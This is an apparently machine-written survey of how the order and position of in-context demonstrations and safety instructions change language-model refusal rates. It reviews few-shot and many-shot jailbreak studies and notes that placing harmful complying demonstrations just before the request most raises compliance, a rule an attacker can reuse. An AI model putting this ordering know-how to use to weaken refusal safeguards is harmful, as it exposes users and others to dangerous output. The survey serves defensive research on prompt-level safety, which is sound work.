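# Order sensitivity of in-context safety steering and the stability of prompt-level defenses

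## How prompts steer refusal, and what order means here

Companies that build chat assistants on large language models train them to refuse certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. This training changes the model's weights, the stored numbers that determine its behavior. How often the model refuses also depends on the rest of the prompt, which is all the text it receives along with the request. A developer who adds written safety rules or worked examples of refusing usually gets more refusals. A user who adds examples in which an assistant answers harmful requests can get fewer. Both are in-context safety steering, and a safeguard that consists only of added text is a prompt-level defense.

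The arrangement of this text matters as well as its content. Order sensitivity is the change in a model's behavior when the same prompt material appears in a different order. It is a practical problem for prompt-level defenses because the developer writes only part of the prompt, and the user, who may be hostile, writes much of the rest.

### From a chat to one sequence of tokens

A chat appears on screen as separate messages, but the model receives it as a single sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments in which it processes text. *Chat templates*, a guide from Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used software library for open models, describes the conversion. The developer's program stores the messages in a list and gives each a role: "system" for instructions to the model, "user" for the person, and "assistant" for the model. A template joins the list into one string and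 adds markers showing where each message begins and whose it is. In one of the guide's examples, the system message is an instruction to answer like a pirate, and the user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting. The template adds a final marker that opens the assistant's turn, and the model continues in pirate speech. Without this marker, a model may carry on writing the user's message instead of replying to it.

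A chat prompt usually contains the system prompt, the earlier turns, the current request and the opening of the reply, in that order. The format has no separate channel for the system prompt, so any priority a model gives it over later text is learned in training, from the markers and the position. The earlier turns don't have to come from a real conversation, because a developer or a user with access to the message list can write them in advance. Demonstrations (example requests with example replies) normally enter a chat prompt this way.

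Position also matters because the model processes the sequence from left to right. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) point out in *Calibrate Before Use* that the order of examples can matter because the model updates its internal state with each token, and the state at any point reflects only what came before. A safety rule placed before the request can therefore change how the model processes the request itself, while a rule placed after it can only change the reply.

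### Learning from examples in the prompt

In-context learning is a change in a model's behavior caused by examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. Zhao and colleagues illustrate it with film reviews. Their prompt labels "Subpar acting" as Negative and "Beautiful film" as Positive, then gives "Amazing" with the label left blank. The model only has to predict the next word, and the two examples establish which two labels are possible and what they mean.

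The idea became widely known through *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3. The paper compared prompts with only an instruction ("zero-shot"), with one demonstration ("one-shot") and with as many as would fit, typically 10 to 100 ("few-shot"). On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, GPT-3 scored 81.5, 84.0 and 85.0 under the three conditions.

Within a year researchers had found that the order of the demonstrations could matter as much as which ones they chose. Zhao and colleagues gave a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters four labeled film reviews and tried every order. Accuracy ranged from 54.3%, close to guessing, to 93.4%. They also found a recency effect. When three positive examples came first and one negative example came last, the model answered Negative nearly 90% of the time. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Fantastically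 Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them*, ran all 24 orders of four examples on GPT-2 and GPT-3 models of several sizes and found that good orders did not carry over from one model to another. One order scored 88.7% on a GPT-2 model with 1.5 billion parameters and 51.6% on the version with 0.8 billion. Across the 24 orders, the scores of the smallest and largest GPT-3 models in the study had a rank correlation of only 0.05. Adding more examples did not reliably help. Both studies tested earlier models on tasks with a right answer, so their results are little guide to how often a current assistant will refuse, but researchers still use the same basic design, holding the examples fixed and changing only their order.

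### Refusing examples and written reminders

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations*, used in-context learning both to strengthen refusal and to weaken it. Their In-Context Defense puts one or two demonstrations before the user's request, each showing a harmful request followed by a refusal. The demonstrations can be about a different subject from the request because they are meant to convey a general readiness to refuse. The matching attack uses demonstrations in which the assistant complies.

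They measured the defense by attack success rate, the share of adversarial prompts judged to have produced harmful output. Against an automated attack that transfers a string optimized on other models, two refusing demonstrations cut the rate on the open model Vicuna from 60% to 4%. Against another, in which a second model keeps rewriting the request, the same demonstrations cut Vicuna's rate only from 59% to 48%, but GPT-4's from 20% to 2%. When the attacker could optimize against the defense, the average rate over three open models fell from 65% to 40%. The defense lowered the rate in these tests, but the size of the reduction depended heavily on the attack and the model.

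Wei and colleagues also offered a simple theory of why so few examples could be enough. They treat the language model as a mixture of two sources of text, a harmful one with weight λ and a safe one with weight 1 − λ. A refusal is more likely under the safe source than under the harmful one by a factor of at least e^Δ, where Δ expresses how distinct the two sources are. Each refusing demonstration therefore shifts the mixture toward the safe source. To bring the expected harmfulness of the reply within ε of the safe source's level, it suffices to have k refusing demonstrations, where

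k ≥ (1/Δ) · (ln 2 + ln(1/(1 − λ)) + ln(1/ε)).

For complying demonstrations, the middle term becomes ln(1/λ), which is large when safety training has made λ small. For example, with λ = 0.01 and ε = 0.05, the bounds are about 3.7/Δ refusing demonstrations and 8.3/Δ complying ones. This fits the experiments, in which the defense needed fewer examples than the attack.

The formula depends on the number of demonstrations but not on their order, because each demonstration contributes a factor to a product. In statistical terms, the demonstrations are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability is the same in any order. Where order effects do occur, at least one assumption of the theory must fail. A likely candidate is the assumption that, within either source, earlier turns do not influence the answer to the current request.

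In one experiment, Wei and colleagues put the developer's refusing demonstrations first and the attacker's complying ones after them, as would happen in a real chat. With ten complying demonstrations, the attack succeeded on Vicuna 87% of the time without a defense and 56% of the time with two refusing demonstrations at the front. The attacker had both more demonstrations and the later position, so this result cannot separate the effect of number from the effect of order. Wei and colleagues noted that a developer could also place the refusing demonstrations after the existing conversation.

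Written instructions are the other main form of prompt-level defense. In *Defending ChatGPT against jailbreak attack via self-reminders*, Xie, Yi and colleagues (2023) placed the user's request between two short passages reminding the model to be responsible and not to generate harmful or misleading content. They tested this on 580 prompts combining 58 jailbreak texts (written to get around a model's safety training) with 10 malicious instructions. The attack success rate on ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, fell from 67.21% to 19.34%. On GPT-4 it fell from 20.00% to 4.65%, and on Vicuna only from 86.69% to 69.62%. Xie and colleagues suggest that a reminder works only if the model's training has already instilled the values it refers to. The starting rate for ChatGPT is high partly because they kept only jailbreak texts that had succeeded against it more than 20% of the time.

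Safety instructions have since become more specific. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) includes a graded set of them, from vague ones such as "Be safety-first when responding" to explicit ones that name what the model should refuse, such as direct requests for harmful or illegal actions. A further group adds a fallback to limit over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests. Under this fallback, the model should translate, summarize or classify harmful text if that is all the user wants, and ask one clarifying question if the intent is unclear.

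### Counting refusals

Three rates recur in this literature, and they answer different questions.

| Measure | Requests tested | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance rate | Harmful | The model does not refuse |
| Attack success rate | Adversarial | A judge finds the output harmful |
| Over-refusal rate | Harmless | The model refuses |

Dai and Patel (2026), in *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, compute the compliance rate as the share of requests that the model does not refuse. They use WildGuard, a classifier model, to judge whether each reply is a refusal, and they tell it that the request is harmful. It does not judge whether the reply would help anyone do harm.

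A reply that doesn't refuse can still be harmless because it is too vague to use, factually wrong, or off topic. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 harmful requests, and 20 of the other 70 replies contain nothing usable. The compliance rate is 70%, but a judge of harmful content would report 50%. If rearranging the prompt then turned 10 of the refusals into unusable replies, the compliance rate would rise to 80% while the rate of harmful content stayed at 50%.

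What counts as a refusal is uncertain. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as a refusal if it looks helpful but withholds the core information. In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) found replies that combine refusal language with an attempted answer, and recorded them separately. Simple text matching does worse on such cases. Wei and colleagues searched replies for phrases such as "I cannot", acknowledged that the method may not be fully reliable, and added a second judge model, with a human to settle disagreements. Because studies measure refusal differently, a ten-point order effect in one need not equal a ten-point effect in another.

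Over-refusal has to be measured alongside the other two, since a model that refused everything would score perfectly on both. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*, measure it on XSTest and OKTest, two sets of benign requests that tend to trigger needless refusals. In their comparison, MUSE, a defense that retrains the model, lowered attack success but raised Llama-3.1-8B's over-refusal rate on XSTest from 9% to 28%.

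### Three meanings of "order"

Researchers use "order" for three different changes to a prompt, and a defense can be stable under one but unstable under another.

*Demonstration order* is the sequence in which the examples appear, with the examples themselves and the request held fixed. Four examples can be arranged in 24 ways. A set of 32 harmless and 32 harmful examples can be arranged in about 1.8 × 10^18 ways, even if examples of the same type are treated as interchangeable, so researchers compare a few patterns, such as all the harmful examples first or all of them last. Dai and Patel found that compliance differed by 35 percentage points between two such patterns in the most sensitive of their four models.

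*Safety-text position* is whether a rule or a refusing example comes before the request, after it, or on both sides. Xie and colleagues found that reminders on both sides protected ChatGPT best, followed by a reminder only before the request, then one only after it. But the better order can vary by model. Suresh and colleagues gave models questions that an image could not answer and instructed them to refuse when the evidence was insufficient. Two models refused more often when the instruction came before the question, and a third when it came after.

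The order of demonstrations and the position of safety text can change together. Chen and colleagues place a single refusing example at the start of an attacker's demonstrations, in the middle of them, or at the end, after the request. Moving the example from the start to the middle changes its place among the demonstrations, while moving it to the end also puts it after the request. A difference in results between the middle and end positions could therefore come from either change.

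*Distance* is the amount of text between the system prompt and the current request. It increases as the conversation grows, even though nothing is reordered. *Invasive Context Engineering to Control Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a rule in the system prompt must lose influence as a result, because the prompt becomes a smaller share of the context. A 500-token system prompt is half of a 1,000-token context but 1% of a 50,000-token one, so its share of the model's attention should also shrink. This is an argument rather than a measurement, and it assumes that attention follows length. A model could instead learn in training to give the opening of a prompt extra weight.

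Such distances are common in agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by calling tools. *Coding Agents with Harness for Safe Robot Control* (2026) describes a robot arm whose instructions state a safety constraint about an obstacle near the beginning. By the time the arm approaches the obstacle, tens of thousands of tokens of tool results and observations have come after that constraint. The system keeps the obstacle's location in tools outside the conversation, so safety does not depend on the model still following the early text.

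The measurements so far are suggestive. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, assigned four current models the role of a student with ADHD and followed them through 28-turn conversations. The models drifted from the role, and repeating the full role description during the conversation reduced the modeled rate of drift by 35 to 38% without ending it. But a model may keep to a role better or worse than it follows a safety rule. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) reports that on one of its test prompts, the share of safe responses from the open model GPT-OSS-20B fell from 0.46 to 0.28 as conversations got longer. The paper does not attribute the fall to accumulated context alone. The content of an adversarial conversation changes as it gets longer, so to isolate the effect of distance, an experimenter would have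 to keep the request fixed and vary only the amount of neutral text before it.

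## How the order of demonstrations changes refusal

In June 2026, Dai and Patel of Capital One measured how demonstration order affects refusal, as part of a broader study of what a model learns from examples of an assistant complying. The assistant helps in every demonstration in their prompts, whether the user's request is harmless (a benign demonstration) or harmful (a harmful one). Because none shows a refusal, the results apply directly to attacks that use demonstrations and only by extension to defenses that do.

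The experiment used four open-weight models, which anyone can download: Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, OLMo-3.1-32B from the Allen Institute for AI, Google DeepMind's Gemma-4-31B and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The number before the B is the approximate parameter count in billions. The test set was 1,404 harmful queries from three public collections. Each query ran twice, with demonstrations randomly redrawn each time, giving 2,808 replies per condition. By a rough calculation, chance alone would move a rate based on that many replies by up to two percentage points.

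The harmful demonstrations came from a separate pool of 1,492 requests, and the benign ones came from UltraChat, a collection of general conversations. Dai and Patel cut each demonstration to 2,000 characters to limit differences in length.

### Five arrangements of the same mix

For the main order test, Dai and Patel used 32 benign and 32 harmful demonstrations and arranged them in five ways:

- harmful last: all the benign ones, then all the harmful ones
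- harmful first: the reverse
- harmful in the middle: 16 benign, 32 harmful, 16 benign
- alternating: one harmful, one benign, and so on
- random

In three of the four models, compliance was highest when the harmful demonstrations came last. It was lower with the alternating and random orders, which gave similar results, and lowest with the harmful demonstrations first or in the middle, where it was nearly equal. Order had almost no effect on GPT-OSS-20B's compliance.

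| Model | Compliance with no demonstrations | Gap between highest and lowest arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | about 35 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | about 19 points |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | about 13 points |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | 1 to 2 points |

This is a recency effect. The alternating arrangement ends with a benign demonstration, yet compliance was well above the lowest level, so the effect does not depend only on the final example. Influence also does not seem to rise evenly from the first position to the last. If it did, compliance in the middle arrangement would match that in the alternating one, because the harmful demonstrations have almost the same average position in both. Instead, it matched compliance in the arrangement with the harmful demonstrations first. In both of these arrangements, the last 16 demonstrations before the request are all benign.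 Dai and Patel conclude that compliance falls when there are no harmful demonstrations near the request, wherever else in the prompt they are.

For Llama, the order of the 64 demonstrations in the evenly mixed set determined whether they raised or lowered compliance with harmful requests. With the harmful demonstrations last, compliance was 7 points higher than with no demonstrations. The arrangements differed by about 19 points, so the lowest must have been roughly 12 points below the rate with no demonstrations. This estimate combines results from two parts of the paper and is approximate, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

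### Uneven mixes

Dai and Patel repeated the test with 16, and again with 48, of the 64 demonstrations showing an assistant answering harmful requests. Putting these harmful demonstrations last still produced the most compliance in most cases. With 16, Gemma complied with 51.1% of requests when the harmful demonstrations came last and with 22% to 32% in the other four arrangements. It complied with 22.4% without any demonstrations, so the 16 harmful ones had almost no net effect in the weakest arrangement.

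In one of the two exceptions, Gemma complied more often with 48 harmful demonstrations under the alternating arrangement (72.5%) than with the harmful ones last (68.3%). The way the alternating prompts were built explains much of this. They alternate harmful and benign demonstrations until one type runs out, then put the rest at the end. With 48 harmful and 16 benign demonstrations, the second half of the prompt therefore contains only harmful ones, so the arrangement is close to putting the harmful ones last.

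The other exception is Llama with 16 harmful demonstrations. Compliance was 19.7% with the harmful ones first, 16.7% with harmful and benign ones alternating, and 15.8% in random order. Dai and Patel suggest that when harmful examples are scarce, benign neighbors dilute their effect. A simpler explanation for the alternating prompts is that the leftover demonstrations are benign and fill the second half, so no harmful example is near the request. The random prompts are harder to explain, because some of their harmful examples fall near the end.

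In Gemma, the order of the harmful demonstrations mattered more than their number. With the harmful demonstrations last, tripling their number from 16 to 48 raised compliance by 17 points, while moving 32 harmful demonstrations from the front to the end raised it by 35. In Llama, quantity mattered more, as the same tripling raised compliance by about 27 points and the change in order raised it by 19.

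Small changes in wording had effects of similar size. When every demonstrated reply opened with a stock phrase of agreement, compliance rose by 9 to 16 points in Llama and OLMo and fell by 19 to 23 points in Gemma. Dai and Patel suggest that the phrase may have made Gemma more cautious or disrupted the format in which it normally complies.

### What compliant examples teach

In the main part of the study, Dai and Patel compare three hypotheses about the mix of demonstrations. N_b is the number of benign demonstrations, N_h is the number of harmful ones, and P is the probability that the model complies with a harmful request.

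Under the *total-count hypothesis*, the model learns from the examples a general rule that the assistant complies, so P depends only on N_b + N_h, and a benign example has the same effect as a harmful one. Under the *harmful-count hypothesis*, P depends only on N_h, because the model already answers harmless requests and more examples of this add no information. Under the *joint-count hypothesis*, P depends on N_b and N_h separately. Benign examples may raise harmful compliance by encouraging general cooperativeness, which Dai and Patel call amplification, or lower it by reinforcing the character of a helpful and harmless assistant, which they call dilution.

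The test of the total-count hypothesis fixed the total at 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 or 128 demonstrations and varied the harmful share from none to all. If only the total mattered, compliance would not change with the harmful share. In Llama, OLMo and Gemma, compliance generally rose as the share increased, and a chi-squared test (which checks whether rates differ by more than chance) rejected the hypothesis for these three models at every total. For GPT-OSS-20B, the test rejected it at four of the six totals, but the differences were small.

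The next test held the number of harmful demonstrations at 8, 16 or 32 and added benign ones. Dai and Patel summarized the results with a logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of compliance:

log(P / (1 − P)) = β₀ + β₁ log(N_h + 1) + β₂ log(N_b + 1).

The coefficient β₂ separates the two remaining hypotheses. A value near zero supports the harmful-count hypothesis, a positive value means amplification, and a negative value means dilution. The last column of the table converts each coefficient into the factor by which the fitted odds of compliance change when the number of benign demonstrations goes from 0 to 31.

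| Model | β₂ | p-value | Change in odds with 31 benign examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.201 | below 0.001 | × 0.50 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.178 | below 0.001 | × 0.54 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | −0.012 | 0.11 | × 0.96 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.032 | 0.011 | × 1.12 |

For Gemma, 31 ordinary helpful exchanges roughly halve the odds that the model answers a harmful request, so if it would otherwise comply half the time, it complies a third of the time. Llama shows nearly the same dilution, and OLMo shows no clear effect. GPT-OSS-20B shows slight amplification, but this result is less certain than its p-value implies because the regression treats about 42,000 replies as independent even though they respond to the same 1,404 requests.

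The content of the benign examples made little difference. Dai and Patel repeated the tests that varied the share of harmful examples, using as benign examples either harmless questions that sound risky or harmless rewrites of the harmful requests that kept their sentence structure. The trends were the same, so neither topic nor length explains why models treat benign and harmful examples differently.

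All of these experiments put the benign demonstrations first and the harmful ones last. Each added benign example therefore went into the part of the prompt farthest from the request, where a recency effect would give it the least influence. Dilution might well be stronger in another order, and OLMo's near-zero coefficient may partly reflect the position of the benign examples. OLMo's compliance was about 13 points lower when the benign examples came last. But this doesn't prove that the benign examples themselves reduced compliance, because putting them last also moves the harmful ones away from the request, and neutral text of the same length might have had the same effect.

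The three hypotheses also cannot explain differences among the five arrangements, because each makes compliance depend only on counts, which are identical across the arrangements. A complete account needs a weight for position too, and so does Wei and colleagues' formula for refusing demonstrations.

### The effect of training stage

OLMo's developers release intermediate versions of the model, so Dai and Patel could look for the point in training at which benign examples stop mattering. The first version comes from supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies. The second adds direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of replies to make the preferred one more likely. The final version adds reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

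After supervised fine-tuning, benign demonstrations made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. The coefficient β₂ was +0.092, so 31 benign examples multiply the odds of compliance by about 1.4. After preference optimization, β₂ was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. It remained so after the last training stage, which lowered compliance overall.

Supervised fine-tuning may leave refusal tied to general cooperativeness, so that a long run of helpful exchanges weakens refusal, and preference optimization may separate the two. Dai and Patel call preference optimization the critical stage but leave open whether anything like this happens inside the model. The comparison covers one family of models and doesn't isolate the effect of the method from that of the data used with it. Dai and Patel report the five arrangements only for the finished models, so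 it is unknown whether preference optimization strengthens or weakens the recency effect.

### Order and selection in ordinary tasks

The evidence on how much order matters compared with the choice of examples is better for tasks with a right answer. In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the two effects separately. They tested open models of 0.5 to 27 billion parameters and GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series, on tasks ranging from sorting news articles to solving math problems. For each task, they drew ten sets of examples, put each set into ten orders, and measured accuracy for each of the 100 combinations.

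Order sensitivity in their study is the standard deviation of accuracy across the ten orders of one set, averaged over the sets. Selection sensitivity is the standard deviation across the ten sets under one order, averaged over the orders. To apply the same order to different examples, they sorted each set alphabetically (by label first in classification tasks), then applied the same permutation to every set.

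Results varied by an average of 1.97 percentage points when the same examples were reordered and 2.25 when different examples were selected, so selection mattered only about 14% more than order. The difference was 9% in classification tasks and 46% in tasks where the model writes out an answer. Larger models tended to vary less with both order and selection, but the relative importance of order did not steadily fall as size increased. GPT-5 nano was more sensitive to order than to selection.

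A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of around 6 points between the best and worst of ten random orders. Dai and Patel found much larger gaps, of 13 to 35 points, in the three models that responded to order. Li and colleagues shuffled at random, while Dai and Patel's largest gaps are between deliberate extremes with all the harmful examples at one end. Most random shuffles of 64 demonstrations would spread the harmful ones fairly evenly, so two shuffles should differ much less than two extremes. Dai and Patel's gaps therefore probably overstate the risk for a developer whose examples are in an arbitrary order, but an attacker who controls the order can choose an extreme one.

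Averages across orders can also hide large effects. When Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models in the refusal study, sorted encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, it scored 32.6% on average across orders. It scored 63.7% with an order that Li and colleagues had chosen in advance using other questions.

They found such orders by trying 128 random ones on a development set, a sample of questions kept apart from the final test. In classification, trying 16 to 32 orders was enough to reach over 98% of the accuracy of the order that scored highest on the final test. Tasks with written answers needed 64 to 100 orders to reach 95%. About 250 development questions were enough for both.

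An order chosen for one task did no better than a random order on another. Li and colleagues tested the best order for GSM8K, a set of school math problems, on the harder problems of MATH, and vice versa. Averaged over nine models, accuracy on GSM8K was 43.9% with its own best order, 40.0% with the best order from MATH and 40.0% with a random order. On MATH the corresponding figures were 18.8%, 14.5% and 14.8%.

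In these two tasks, an order is a permutation of an alphabetical list, so there is little reason to expect it to suit a different list. The "harmful last" rule, however, arranges demonstrations by content, and in the refusal study it ranked at or near the top in all three models that responded to order. An attacker can therefore reuse a rule of this kind on a new model without first searching for a good order.

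Ordinary tasks do not always favor later material either. Zhao and colleagues found a strong recency effect in GPT-3, but Nguyen and Wong (2023), in *In-context Example Selection with Influences*, found a weak one in OPT-6.7B. They tried 100 examples in every order, four at a time, and estimated that an example's influence on accuracy was about 2 percentage points larger in the last position than in the first. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found components in three small models that work against the most recent label and so remove a recency bias. *Does Every Instance Count Equally?* (2026) reports a pattern closer to primacy. When models were given several items in a single prompt, accuracy was generally highest if the items with the most common label came first, and it differed by at least 40 points between the best and worst arrangements in every model. These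 items were inputs for the model to process, so the result may not apply to demonstrations.

### Other evidence on refusal

Dai and Patel describe their order test as exploratory. They report no significance tests for the five arrangements, although the gaps are so large that tests are hardly necessary. They used one source of benign examples and one classifier to detect refusals. Their sample was small, with four open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, none at the frontier in 2026. The study also leaves open whether *refusing* demonstrations gain influence when they come later, a question that matters more for defense. Chen and colleagues found that a single refusing example protected Llama best when it came after the request.

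No one appears to have published a direct replication as of early December 2026. The closest test on a commercial model is in *Involuntary In-Context Learning* (2026), where attack success on GPT-5.4 was 6% with the harmful examples first, 52% with them last and 76% with the two types alternating. The prompts had an unusual format and each rate rests on only 50 attempts, so the difference between the two higher rates is uncertain, but the drop when harmful examples come first is much clearer. The paper attributes this drop to early detection, in which a cluster of harmful material at the start makes the model more likely to refuse before the examples can take effect. Early detection could also explain why the harmful-first arrangement did poorly in Dai and Patel's experiment, but not why harmful examples in the middle did equally poorly, since those prompts open with 16 benign exchanges.

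*PANDAS* (2025) reports that order had little effect when every demonstration was harmful. In a preliminary test on Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B, most of 30 successful prompts still succeeded after a random reshuffle, and unsuccessful ones still failed. This is consistent with the large order effect that Dai and Patel found in the same Llama model, because their arrangements changed which type of demonstration was nearest the request, and reshuffling demonstrations of a single type does not. But the test recorded only success or failure, so it could have missed moderate changes in the probability of refusal.

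Several studies have varied the position of harmful material other than demonstrations, with conflicting results. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) found that most models gave harmful responses most often when the harmful content was in the middle of the user's text, where harmful demonstrations had little effect. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input*, Ghorbanpour and Fraser (2025) found that models generally detected harmful sentences more reliably at the beginning of the input, a primacy effect in recognition rather than refusal. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) scattered fragments of a harmful request through long documents and found little evidence that models were especially vulnerable to fragments in the middle. The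 recency effect among demonstrations therefore does not reliably predict how a model will treat harmful text in a document.

The best evidence for newer commercial systems concerns a single earlier turn. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) tested nine production models in August 2026 with requests for negative opinions about institutions, which are much milder than the requests in the other studies. Adding one harmless question and answer before the request lowered compliance in all nine models, by 3.7 to 34.5 points. This resembles the dilution in Gemma and Llama, though here there were no harmful demonstrations to dilute.

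An earlier refusal, by contrast, affected models differently. When the model had just refused a more extreme version of the same request, compliance rose from 29.3% to 65.8% in Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and fell from 24.7% to 1.7% in Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Jordan varied which turn came first but did not reorder a fixed set of turns, so these are not strictly order effects. But if an earlier refusal can shift compliance in opposite directions in two models, a developer can't assume that demonstrations of refusal tested on one model will have the same effect on another.

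## Why later examples weigh more

A learner that treats its examples as independent evidence about one fixed fact reaches the same conclusion whatever order they arrive in. Three of the four models in Dai and Patel's refusal study do not behave this way, and how they deviate helps narrow down what happens inside them.

### A learner that ignores order

Bayesian updating is the standard mathematical description of learning from evidence. Let θ stand for the unknown fact. In the refusal experiments, θ could be the kind of assistant the prompt depicts, either one that answers harmful requests or one that refuses them. The learner starts with a prior probability p(θ). Each example z then multiplies it by a likelihood p(z | θ), the probability of seeing that example if θ is true:

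p(θ | z₁, …, z_N) ∝ p(θ) · p(z₁ | θ) · p(z₂ | θ) · … · p(z_N | θ).

The order of the factors makes no difference, as in Wei and colleagues' formula for refusal demonstrations. Suppose the prior odds that the assistant answers harmful requests are 1 to 99, each harmful demonstration multiplies the odds by 1.2, and benign demonstrations don't change them. After 32 harmful demonstrations the odds are about 3.5 to 1, a probability of 78%, whether the 32 came first, last or scattered among benign ones.

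Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, explain why the connection also runs the other way. A learner that treats examples as independent once θ is known assigns the same joint probability to every order, which makes the examples exchangeable. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, any learner that treats an endless sequence of examples as exchangeable is, under mild conditions, doing Bayesian updating of this form. Its prediction for the next example is a ratio of two joint probabilities:

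p(z_{N+1} | z₁, …, z_N) = p(z₁, …, z_{N+1}) / p(z₁, …, z_N).

Shuffling the first N examples changes neither the numerator nor the denominator of the predictive probability, so a model whose predictions depend on the order cannot be doing exact Bayesian updating over exchangeable examples. The 13- to 35-point gaps between arrangements rule this out for Gemma, Llama and OLMo.

A model can reason well and still give later examples more weight. In a real conversation the subject and the speakers' intentions can change, so recent turns often predict the next one better than older turns do. A Bayesian learner that allowed for such changes would discount older evidence and show a recency effect too. The order effect does rule out the simpler idea that a model treats demonstrations as interchangeable evidence about a fixed fact.

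Falck and colleagues tested a related requirement, the martingale property. If a learner extends a data set with examples generated from its own predictions, those examples add no new information, so its forecast should not change on average. They gave language models 50 simulated coin flips with a known bias and had them generate 25 or 100 more. Over 25 flips, most models stayed within the range of an exact Bayesian model, with GPT-4 the main exception. Over 100 flips, they deviated more often. In a test with numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both deviated in a test with short text records of symptoms and diagnoses.

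These results are weaker evidence about order than a test that directly reshuffles the examples. Exchangeability implies the martingale property, but a model could pass a test for that property and still be sensitive to order. The models also date from 2020 to 2023, and none of the tasks involved refusal.

A language model can still respond to the *number* of examples in a roughly Bayesian way. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2025) fits a Bayesian model with diminishing returns. It discounts the total evidence from N examples more heavily as N grows, so the log-odds of the learned behavior rise linearly with N^(1−α) instead of N. The probability then follows an S-shaped curve and can seem to jump after a certain number of examples. But at any given N the discount is the same for every example, so order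 has no effect in this model, just as in the original one.

### A learner that forgets

The simplest learner with a recency effect keeps one running estimate, m, of how far the assistant in the prompt goes along with harmful requests. With each new example it moves the estimate a fixed fraction a of the way toward that example:

m_t = (1 − a) · m_{t−1} + a · x_t,

where x_t is 1 for a harmful demonstration and 0 for a benign one. Substituting each step into the next gives

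m_N = (1 − a)^N · m₀ + Σ a(1 − a)^(N−t) · x_t.

Example t of N therefore has weight a(1 − a)^(N−t). The last example has weight a, and each earlier example has (1 − a) times the weight of the one after it. With a = 0.1, an example's weight halves for every six or seven examples that follow it, and the last of 64 examples has about 760 times the weight of the first.

The last k examples have a combined weight of 1 − (1 − a)^k. For the arrangements in the refusal study, with a = 0.1, 32 harmful demonstrations at the end of 64 have a combined weight of 1 − 0.9³² = 0.97. In the middle, their weight is 0.9¹⁶ − 0.9⁴⁸ = 0.18, and at the front it is 0.9³² − 0.9⁶⁴ = 0.03. The figure for the alternating arrangement assumes that the harmful demonstration comes first in each pair.

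| Arrangement | Weight on harmful half, a = 0.1 | Weight on harmful half, a = 0.2 | Observed compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful last | 0.97 | 1.00 | Highest |
| Random (average) | 0.50 | 0.50 | Intermediate |
| Alternating | 0.47 | 0.44 | Intermediate |
| Harmful in the middle | 0.18 | 0.03 | Lowest, nearly tied |
| Harmful first | 0.03 | 0.00 | Lowest, nearly tied |

One parameter is enough to reproduce the broad ranking in the three models that responded to order, but it fits the details less well. With a = 0.1, harmful demonstrations in the middle have over five times the weight of those at the front, yet compliance in the two arrangements was almost the same. Faster forgetting removes most of this discrepancy, as the column for a = 0.2 shows. A threshold below which extra weight doesn't affect refusal would do the same.

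A running average fits the uneven mixes less well. When 16 of Llama's 64 demonstrations were harmful, Llama complied slightly more often if the harmful ones all came first than if the order was random. A running average with a = 0.1 predicts the opposite, because it gives the harmful demonstrations a weight of 0.005 when they come first and about 0.25 when the order is random. No positive value of a reverses that ranking. When 48 of Gemma's demonstrations were harmful, the average gave them a weight of 0.98 in the alternating order and 0.99 when they came last, so alternating should have produced marginally less compliance, but it produced about four points more.

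A running average also levels off too soon as examples are added. With a = 0.1, a prompt of 32 harmful demonstrations already has 97% of the greatest possible effect. Chen and colleagues report that the attack success rate on an undefended Qwen2.5-7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as harmful demonstrations increased from 32 to 256, which would be a large rise to come from the remaining 3%. The starting figure is uncertain, however, because their main results give 39.5% for 32 demonstrations. A better description would probably combine a discount for distance from the request with a total that keeps growing with the number of examples.

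### Where position enters a transformer

The running average describes behavior without saying how a model produces it. Language models of this kind are transformers, which process text mainly through attention. Each token has an internal state, a list of numbers that the model revises layer by layer. In each layer, components called attention heads add to a token's state a weighted mixture of information from other tokens. A head first gives every available token a score s, then converts the scores into weights that sum to 1:

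weight of token j = e^(s_j) / Σ e^(s_k).

Attention by itself would treat the prompt as an unordered collection, because a weighted sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Two other parts of the design make order matter. *Causal attention* lets each token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. *Position encoding* adds information about each token's position. In the rotary version, which Llama models use, the score between two tokens depends on the distance between them.

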